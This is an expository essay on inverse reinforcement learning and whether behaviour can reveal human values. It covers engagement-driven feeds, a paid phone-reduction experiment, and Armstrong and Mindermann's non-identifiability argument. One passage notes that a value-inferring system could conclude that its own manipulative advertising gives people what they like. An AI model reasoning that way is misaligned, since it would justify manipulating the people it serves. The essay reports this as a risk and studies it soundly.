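Each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. With probability p the item appeals to it, and the user automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, after which further items are worth nothing to it. After each item, there is a probability q that it still wants more. For every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have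 done with the time.

A user consumes an average of 1/(1 − q) items before she has had enough. The impulsive self then keeps her there for p/(1 − p) more. Her expected net benefit from a session is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Suppose each item is worth 2 to the reflective self while it still wants more, and the time is worth 1.

| Feed | Items she wanted | Extra items | Session length | Net benefit |
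|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.9, p = 0.5) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| More tempting (q = 0.9, p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Much more tempting (q = 0.9, p = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| More satisfying (q = 0.95, p = 0.5) | 20 | 1 | 21 | 19 |

The last two feeds both lengthen the session from 11 items to about 20, but one nearly eliminates the benefit and the other more than doubles it. If the platform raised p further, to 0.95, the user would spend 19 extra items' worth of time on each visit and lose 9 overall. Her reflective self decides whether to open the app and can foresee this loss, so she would stop using it. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

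A softmax model that treats all items alike would badly misjudge the tempting feed. In the original feed, the user continues ten times for each time she leaves, so the model infers that continuing is worth log 10, or 2.3, more than leaving. In the much more tempting feed, she continues 18 times for each time she leaves, and the inferred difference rises to 2.9. The model would correctly predict her average session length in both feeds, but its inferred rewards would imply that she likes the tempting one more.

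In this model, more engagement isn't always bad, and neither is appealing to the impulsive self. A platform has to find out whether a change it made was good or bad. To do this, Kleinberg and colleagues propose combining the platform's behavioural records with a small amount of other data.

### Paying people to use their phones less

An experiment can provide such data without relying only on what people say. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song did this in *Digital Addiction* (2022), a study of about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. An app recorded how long participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

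The researchers offered one randomly chosen group $50 for each hour by which they reduced their average daily use over 20 days, or $2.50 for each hour avoided. A separate random draw let some participants set daily time limits on their own apps. The limits took effect the next day, so people were deciding about their future use rather than what to do at that moment.

The payment treatment tests whether phone use is habit-forming. If it is, people who cut down for the money should still use their phones less after the payments stop, and they did. The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, while they lasted. Use was still 19 minutes a day lower over the following three weeks and 12 minutes lower over the three weeks after that. Some of the lasting reduction could also come from learning, if people discovered that they didn't miss the apps.

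Letting participants limit their own app use tests for self-control problems. Someone who expects to agree with her own later choices has no reason to restrict them, and if she sets limits anyway, they should make little difference. Participants who could set limits used the apps 22 minutes (16%) less per day, although nobody paid them to cut back.

Together, the two results give a rough dollar value for temptation. If a price of $2.50 an hour reduces use by 56 minutes, and use responds in proportion to price, then a price of about $1 an hour would match the limits' 22-minute reduction. People therefore behave as if an hour on these apps were worth about $1 more to them in the moment than when they plan ahead. This calculation leaves out habits. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used a fuller economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This figure can be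 larger than 16% partly because giving in today strengthens the habit and so increases use tomorrow. The limits were also optional, and people who don't recognise their own self-control problems may not set strict ones.

Readers of serial fiction may restrain themselves in a similar way. *Time-Inconsistent Preferences and Strategic Self-Control in Digital Content Consumption* describes a large Chinese book platform on which a third of customers consistently paid by the chapter, though a monthly subscription would have cost them much less. In the study's model, these customers overpay so that they will read less later, and removing the option to pay by the chapter would make customers worse off. Customers might also pay by the chapter because they dislike subscriptions or misjudge how much they will read, and payment records alone may not distinguish these explanations. But inferring a reward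 on the assumption that every payment is a sign of enjoyment would rule out self-restraint from the start. Some of the "Wait & Read" group on the platform Lee and colleagues studied might likewise be using the wait to limit their reading.

### The assumption that makes this a claim about value

None of these experiments measures value directly. Suppose that on Sunday a woman limits her use of the app to 60 minutes a day, and on Tuesday she overrides the limit and uses it for 90. Her behaviour doesn't show which choice reflects what she values. If Sunday's does, the extra 30 minutes were a mistake. But she may have used the app exactly as much as she wanted on Tuesday, and the limit may have been the mistake, perhaps because she failed to foresee how lonely she would be that evening.

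Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's estimate supports a claim about value only if we assume that the choices people make in advance are the ones that count. Kleinberg and colleagues make the same assumption explicitly when they treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual preferences. The assumption is reasonable for someone who repeatedly sets limits, breaks them and regrets it, but much less so for someone who abandons a strict plan and is glad afterwards. Philosophers disagree about whether behaviour could ever settle which choice should count.

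Some researchers avoid the problem by making weaker claims about the inferred reward. *Understanding electricity consumption behaviour through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies adversarial IRL to household electricity records and presents the inferred reward as a compact summary compatible with them, not as a direct measure of what households prefer.

### When people's answers are wrong

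What people say they want is also imperfect evidence, because they may give the answer that makes them look good. A user who enjoys furious political arguments might tell a researcher that she would rather see fewer of them. This could produce part of the gap in the Twitter study, because the algorithm's political tweets were angrier, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. The feed built from participants' answers contained about as many attacks on their political opponents as the algorithm's did, and participants who only wanted to appear fair-minded would presumably have rejected those attacks. This isn't conclusive, since their friends may approve of hostility to the other side.

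People may also answer carelessly, especially after rating fifteen tweets. Milli and colleagues excluded participants who failed attention checks, but acknowledge that fatigue may have affected the results. Random answers would make the two sets of tweets look more alike. If a fifth of answers were random, a true difference of 0.20 points would shrink to 0.16. Because the tweets appeared in random order, carelessness could hide a preference for the algorithm's choices, but it is unlikely to make people appear to dislike its political tweets.

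A more serious objection is that people's statements often predict their later behaviour poorly. Someone may say she wants documentaries and then watch quiz shows. In the phone experiment, people seemed partly unaware of their self-control problems and inattentive to how habits form, so their forecasts of their own use were unreliable. In the driving studies, many people were wrong about which car drove like them.

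Self-control problems would produce a mismatch between what people say they want and what they do, so the mismatch doesn't show whether the stated preference or the inferred reward is wrong. A better test of a stated preference is whether it predicts choices made with time to think, such as whether to mute an account, set a limit or keep a new feed after a month's trial. Stated preferences can also be more stable than choices, as Bagaïni and colleagues found for attitudes to risk.

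### Feeds ranked by stated values

Asking people about every tweet would be exhausting, so some researchers have asked about their general values instead. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), Farnaz Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let users weight basic human values from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Their system estimated how strongly each post expressed each value and ranked the feed accordingly. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, users could produce feeds that reflected their chosen values and differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement.

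This shows that the controls work. It is weaker evidence that people are better off with them, because a feed built from someone's stated weights will tend to match those weights whether or not they enjoy reading it. General values may also be a poor guide to which posts someone wants to see. For example, a user who puts a high weight on caring for others may not want a feed full of charity appeals.

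Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, labelled the values expressed in posts from the existing X feeds of 715 American users and compared them with which posts the algorithm promoted. They conclude that the feed is out of line with users' stated values, and attribute this to tensions between values in what people engage with. If they are right, a more accurate model of engagement would not fix the problem, because it would reproduce those tensions more closely.

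A longer trial could compare the two kinds of ranking more fairly. Researchers could give people an engagement-ranked feed for one month and a feed ranked by their stated values for another, in random order and without labels. Each person would then choose a feed for the next three months, and the choice would take effect a week later so that momentary temptation didn't influence it. Some people would probably spend more time on the engagement-ranked feed but choose the other one. A reward inferred from their minutes of use would fail to predict that choice, even though it correctly predicted their behaviour on the app.

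## Whether any behavioural test can separate values from mistakes

A reward might predict both how long people stay on a feed and which feed they later choose for themselves, but it would not show which of the two choices was the mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no record of behaviour can settle a question like this, even if the analyst knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

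### A chess player who may want to lose

Armstrong and Mindermann treat behaviour as the result of a reward and a planner. The planner is a model of how the agent turns the reward into a policy, and it may include any bias or mistake. The analyst sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

Suppose a chess player usually plays well but sometimes leaves her queen where her opponent can take it. Her moves fit at least three explanations. The most obvious is that she wants to win and plans sensibly, with lapses. She could also want to lose, but be so bad at getting what she wants that she picks the moves least likely to achieve it. Or she could want nothing at all, and her planner could be a complete list of moves that ignores the reward.

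The softmax choice rule can describe someone who tends to choose what they value less. Reversing the sign of every reward reverses the sign of every action's value, but reversing the sign of the noise σ as well leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The driver at the junction takes the highway on 73% of mornings if it is worth 1 more to her than the alternative and σ is 1, or if it is worth 1 less and σ is −1. IRL methods normally allow only positive values of σ, so they assume without testing that people tend to choose what they value.

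For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. One such planner returns the policy whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward.

This matters if a machine has to act on the answer. Suppose it must choose between two options for someone, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. Picking one could leave her 2 worse off than the other would have, whereas tossing a coin limits her expected loss to at most 1, and no other method has a smaller worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, in which every policy the machine could follow risks at least half of the largest possible loss.

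### Whether simplicity picks out the right explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, does not justify rejecting the would-be loser and the list of moves, even though most people would reject both as contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

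Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour are enough to compute the policy, because a program can run the planner on the reward. This takes only a short extra instruction, of length a:

K(policy) ≤ K(planner, reward) + a

In the other direction, a program that produces the policy needs only a short addition, of length b, to present it as a planner that ignores its reward:

K(list planner, empty reward) ≤ K(policy) + b

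The list of moves with an empty reward is therefore at most a + b longer than the simplest explanation that fits. The same holds for a planner that looks only one step ahead, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person would have done and 0 for everything else. Reversing the signs of a planner and its reward also adds very little length, so the explanation that the player wants to lose is about as simple as the one that they want to win.

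The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation takes a single character to write, so Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which these basic operations are short. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

Occam's razor could still favour the sensible explanation if the odd ones were only almost as simple. In a common version of the razor, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's prior probability. If the sensible explanation were only 20 bits shorter than its rivals, its prior probability would be about a million times that of each rival. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a further claim, which they offer as a conjecture, that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the odd ones.

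One argument is that a sensible explanation of behaviour has to state which patterns are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods. A sensible explanation has to classify that influence as a bias, but not classify paying more for better chocolate as one. It also has to give the size of the bias, which seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People disagree about these judgements. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and participants who judged a well-known puzzle about gambles sometimes changed their minds about the rational answer after hearing an argument. The record of behaviour doesn't settle these disagreements, so an explanation that includes one of the disputed judgements contains information beyond that record.

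A program can contain extra information without being longer. The laws of physics imply things that a record of past events does not, such as what would have happened under different conditions, yet they may still be the shortest way to generate that record. The shortest program that plays good chess probably contains the aim of checkmate and a search method rather than a list of moves. If people are like this, a sensible explanation that separates their values from their mistakes might be shorter than a list of their actions.

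This objection leaves the conjecture open, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the player wants to lose. A program that searches for the lowest score is about as long as one that searches for the highest, and any difference of a few bits comes from the programming language rather than the player.

### Why better prediction does not help

Collecting data from several environments can narrow down observationally equivalent rewards, but it cannot help here. The chess player's policy specifies a move for every position, so all three explanations predict the same move in any new position.

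Introducing new incentives doesn't separate values from mistakes either. A toll that cuts the ordinary driver's highway use from 73% to 62% has the same effect on the driver with reversed signs, who likes paying tolls but tends to choose what she likes least. An analyst can rule out the second driver only by assuming that people dislike tolls. Likewise, the forecasts of school attendance in Mexico would have been just as accurate if the families had hated money and reliably acted against their own wishes.

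Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, produced a practical example. They simulated people moving through small mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. They then inferred the rewards in several ways and scored each result twice. One score was the share of moves it predicted correctly in new mazes, with the same rewards but different walls. The other was the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred reward. The results for simulated people who planned perfectly were:

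| How the method handled the planner | Moves predicted in new mazes | True reward collected |
|---|---|---|
| Learned it together with the reward, with no assumptions about rationality | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Did the same, but started from a planner trained to be optimal | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learned it first from mazes with known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Assumed near-optimal planning and calculated it exactly | 25.7% | 98.1% |

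The method that predicted moves best inferred the worst reward, while the one that predicted them worst inferred the best reward. This is partly because many squares have several equally good moves, so a planner that knows the rewards perfectly may still predict a different move from the one the person made. But the method with no assumptions collected 2.6% for all 12 kinds of simulated people, which suggests that its rewards contained almost no information about them. It seems to have put nearly all of that information into the planner, much like the list of chess moves.

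In an essay for the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed. He may be in denial about the risks, or convinced that he would relapse. A reward function that assigns positive value to smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of hypothetical situations, but this does not show that he values smoking or that a machine should offer him cigarettes.

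Manipulation raises the same problem. If an advertisement tricks people into buying a product, one explanation is that they plan perfectly and want the product whenever they have seen the advertisement. Another is that the advertisement interfered with their planning without changing what they want. Both explanations predict every sale, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system that accepts the first will infer that its own manipulation gives people what they like.

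### Which errors an inferred reward survives

In practice, analysts choose a behavioural model and hope that small errors in it do little harm. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are harmless. They studied a softmax rule in which the person expects to choose perfectly from the next step on. With unlimited data, an analyst who uses this rule infers a reward with the correct optimal policy as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation, whatever the exact probabilities.

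This result allows for occasional lapses but not for habitual mistakes. If Bob would be better off not smoking but smokes most of the time anyway, the condition fails. Checking the condition also requires knowing which action is best for him, which is what the analyst was trying to find out.

The guarantee is much narrower if the reward must rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one. The softmax rule is then robust only to a wrong noise level σ, as is the maximum causal entropy model, in which people expect their later choices to be noisy too. A model that assumes people never make mistakes is not robust to any error, even for finding the best policy.

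None of these models guarantees the correct optimal policy if the analyst has the wrong discount factor or is wrong about where actions lead. Skalse and Abate later proved that the inferred reward may not be close to correct however small the error in the discount factor, contrary to what they had presumed in 2022.

In the junction example, the driver's discount factor is 0.9, but the analyst assumes 0.89. Under his assumption, a reward of 891 for the highway and −1,000 for the harbour fits her behaviour, because the highway is worth 891 − 890 = 1. At her real discount factor, the same reward makes the highway worth 891 − 900 = −9, so the side road is the better choice.

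The example needs enormous rewards that almost cancel. If the analyst kept every weight between -2 and 2, the same mistake would change the highway's value by at most 0.02. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still allowed. The theorems therefore concern what an analyst can guarantee without such restrictions, and do not show that a typical fit is badly wrong.

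Steinhardt and Evans worry more that the analyst will misunderstand the person's circumstances. An analyst who wrongly believes someone could have taken an action may conclude that she valued avoiding it. For example, if someone walks to a café and finds it closed, an analyst who thinks it was open may conclude that she wanted a walk. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites research in which wrong assumptions about the available options led to catastrophic errors.

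Some important actions never enter the record. A website may log months of reading for a course but not the exam or job the reading was for, so an analyst might infer that the student reads for pleasure. Even a complete video leaves room for dispute about what counts as an action. If a pilot who is attacked hits back by reflex, an analyst whose software labels the blow as an action has already assumed that it reveals something about the pilot's values.

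Planning mistakes can also make a strong wish look like indifference. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a woman who had nine days to finish a tedious task and left it until the last day. After six days, a standard model assigned a very high probability to her not caring about finishing it. A model that allowed that she might give too much weight to the present never assigned this a high probability.

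A model with the correct goal can predict behaviour less accurately than one with the wrong goal. If someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, a model based on her enjoying boring work is right 99% of the time. A model with the correct goal that mistimes a few of her actions may score lower.

### Assuming that people are roughly sensible

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that their argument applies to all understanding of other people. When a child reaches for a cup, a parent could suppose that the child hates the cup and is very bad at avoiding it. Nobody takes this seriously, and people still understand each other well enough to choose presents the other person will like. If a modest assumption of rationality is enough for friends and parents, it should be enough for IRL.

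Armstrong and Mindermann largely accept this. They note that people often agree about what others want and when they are making mistakes, and infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions and see finding a minimal set as the next step. Their result rules out only methods that make no such assumptions.

In the maze experiments, starting from the assumption of an optimal planner raised the average share of the true reward collected from 2.6% to 86.4%.

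This reply adds the premise that people usually act in ways that serve their aims. Shah and colleagues could check this premise because they had written the simulated people's aims themselves. For real people, checking it requires knowing their aims from a source other than their behaviour. Evolution doesn't provide that knowledge, since natural selection acts on behaviour, and a creature whose wants and planning were both reversed would behave the same way and survive equally well.

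The premise is also too weak to settle the disputes that matter most. Suppose a woman takes dessert at her canteen on 73% of days. Dessert may be worth 1 more to her than going without, or it may be worth 1 less, with temptation at the counter adding 2. She is roughly sensible in both cases, so the assumption that rules out the chess player who wants to lose does not help us choose between them.

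Having her order in advance, away from the counter, would provide more evidence. If temptation explains her choices, she should order dessert on only 27% of days. But treating the advance order as the better guide to her values requires the same further assumption as the economists' estimate of digital addiction.

### Learning people's mistakes where the goal is known

Researchers can study people's mistakes on tasks where the goal is not in doubt, instead of assuming how people plan. Knowing the reward makes the other unknowns easier to infer. In Rawat and Rust's example, an analyst can take a tennis server's reward to be 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise, and then infer the server's beliefs.

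The proof in *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) pairs someone who misperceives payouts with someone who perceives them accurately but faces different payout rates. For example, if a slot machine pays on 80% of plays and a player mistakes a quarter of her wins for losses, she sees it pay on 60%. An accurate player at a machine that really pays on 60% can have the same experiences and make the same choices. An observer who sees only the choices cannot tell which player has the bias, but one who also knows the payout rates could.

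A mistake can help an analyst infer someone's preferences once the analyst understands it. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a dangerous hole with a prize on either side of it. A rational person walks away regardless of which prize she prefers, so her choice doesn't reveal her preference. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the prize she likes more.

Shah and colleagues trained a neural-network planner on 7,000 examples of behaviour with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards behind another 1,000. Acting on the inferred rewards earned, on average, 89.5% of the true reward. The figure was 79.7% when they trained the same type of network to imitate softmax choice, and 67.0% when they trained it to imitate perfect planning. But the network planned imperfectly, and they thought the loss from using it instead of an exact calculation outweighed the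 benefit of learning the biases.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoid that loss by not modelling the planner. They train a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, using examples where both are known. On the maze test, the network did at least as well as Shah and colleagues' method for every kind of simulated person.

They also tested it on a simulated robot arm. In some demonstrations, the demonstrator only pointed towards where an object should go and never picked it up. A new policy trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Methods that imitated the demonstrations made no progress. In another test, the demonstrators systematically reached for the wrong place, which in the extreme case was the mirror image of the goal. The network performed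 better with these systematic errors than with random ones, because a consistent error can be reversed. The known goals therefore let it infer the goal from behaviour much like that of the chess player who wants to lose.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, no method can do better than theirs from the same behaviour. The proof assumes that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples. The network cannot recover information that the behaviour lacks, so if two goals always produce the same behaviour, it returns an average of their rewards.

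When applied to real people, this approach also assumes that the researchers know what people were trying to do in the training tasks, and that people make the same mistakes when pursuing their own aims. Paying people to reach a target can make the first assumption more plausible, but a father paid to win at chess may still let his daughter beat him.

The second premise is partly testable. An experimenter can learn what mistakes people make on some assigned tasks and try to predict their mistakes on another. Existing evidence is not encouraging. Pike and colleagues found that parameters with similar meanings mostly did not agree across laboratory tasks, and Shah and colleagues call the premise a very strong assumption because people may have different biases in different tasks. Even a good result would concern only assigned goals, because an experimenter cannot assign a woman her real attitude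 to dessert and then measure how well she acts on it.

### Keeping every reward that fits

Another reply is that a machine may not need to know which reward is right. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep a set of candidate rewards. The analyst declares how far each demonstrator's behaviour might fall short of the best possible result, and the method keeps only the rewards that satisfy every declaration.

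Suppose two doctors have the same aims and choose among treatments A, B and C, whose rewards are positive and add up to 1. The analyst assumes that the doctor who always gives A does at most 0.1 worse than the best possible, and that the doctor who always gives B does at most 0.3 worse. These limits exclude a reward of 0.9 for A and 0.05 for each of the others, because B would then be 0.85 worse than A. Many possible rewards remain, and the best treatment differs among them. But a machine that gives A will do at most 0.1 worse than the best under any of them.

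Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set of candidate rewards. They also prove that, if the demonstrators vary enough in the right ways, the set can narrow to rewards under which the ideal behaviour is best, even if nobody in the data comes close to that behaviour. The method needs no softmax rule, and it excludes most reversed rewards because someone who did the opposite of what she wanted would exceed any strict limit on her mistakes.

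The guarantee depends entirely on the declared limits, which are claims about how badly people fall short of their own aims. If the doctor who gives A is really 0.5 worse than the best, the true reward may lie outside the set of rewards that fit the limits, and the guarantee fails. The doctors' behaviour cannot reveal this error, because a reward that values all treatments equally makes every doctor's choice optimal and so satisfies any limits the analyst declares. The set is therefore never empty, and the analyst gets no warning that the limits are wrong.

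### Looking at how a decision was made

Evidence from outside behaviour could break some of these ties. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand. She loses only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he is playing with great confidence. Her decision to stay in fits two rewards that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the tens.

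If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to find out whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she stayed in because the estimate was high or because it was low. This works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. A brain has no such labels, so a neuroscientist would have to work out what each signal represents, partly by relating it to behaviour.

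### What it would mean to get someone's values right

Some theories of preference deny that there is anything to discover beyond the choices themselves. Economists in the tradition of Paul Samuelson treat preferences as revealed by choices, and on the strictest version of this view a preference is just a pattern of choice. The player who wants to win and the player who wants to lose are then two descriptions of the same pattern rather than rival explanations of it, like one temperature given in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

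The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo kills himself because he believes that Juliet is dead, and it would be absurd to conclude that he prefers death to a life with her. Johanna Thoma, who defends revealed preference, concedes only that economists have to describe the options as the person sees them. Romeo then chose between death and a life without Juliet, and his preference can still be a pattern in his choices.

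On Thoma's view, an analyst has correctly inferred a reward if it represents the person's choices among options described in this way. Prediction and transfer are then the right tests, although the analyst still needs evidence about what people believe. This view implies that Bob prefers smoking if he knowingly keeps choosing it. An economist forecasting cigarette sales may be happy to accept that, but a machine meant to look after Bob needs more than a representation of his choices.

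The economist Amartya Sen argued that we cannot interpret people's choices from the choices alone. A guest may take an apple when the bowl holds two but decline when only one is left, because taking the last one would be rude. An analyst who ignores manners would conclude that the guest wants an apple in the first case but not in the second. Sen also pointed out that people sometimes act out of commitment, knowing that another choice would be better for them. A correct account would therefore have to separate what the guest would enjoy from what she feels she ought to do, which is impossible with only one number per action.

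Hausman defines a preference as an overall judgement that compares alternatives on everything the person considers relevant. On this view, an inferred reward is correct if it matches that judgement. The person's choices are evidence of the judgement, and so are their beliefs, reasons and statements. If a woman takes dessert at lunch every day but sincerely judges that she would do better without it, a reward that perfectly predicts her choices is wrong.

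The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to measure welfare by relying as closely as possible on people's choices. In their approach, one option is better for someone than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. The analyst first excludes choices that other evidence makes suspect, such as those of a shopper who misread a label. A correct reward would agree with any ranking the remaining choices support.

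This approach is hard to combine with the softmax rule, which gives every option some chance of being chosen. Given enough days, the woman at the canteen will sometimes choose dessert and sometimes go without, so the approach ranks neither option above the other unless the analyst treats her rarer choices as mistakes. The same problem arises if she always declines dessert when she orders in advance and always takes it at the counter. Unless there is a reason to discard one kind of choice, the approach leaves the two options unranked. A single reward function cannot leave them unranked, because it gives each option a number and so either ranks them or makes them exactly equal. A set of reward functions could, if some favoured dessert and others favoured going without.
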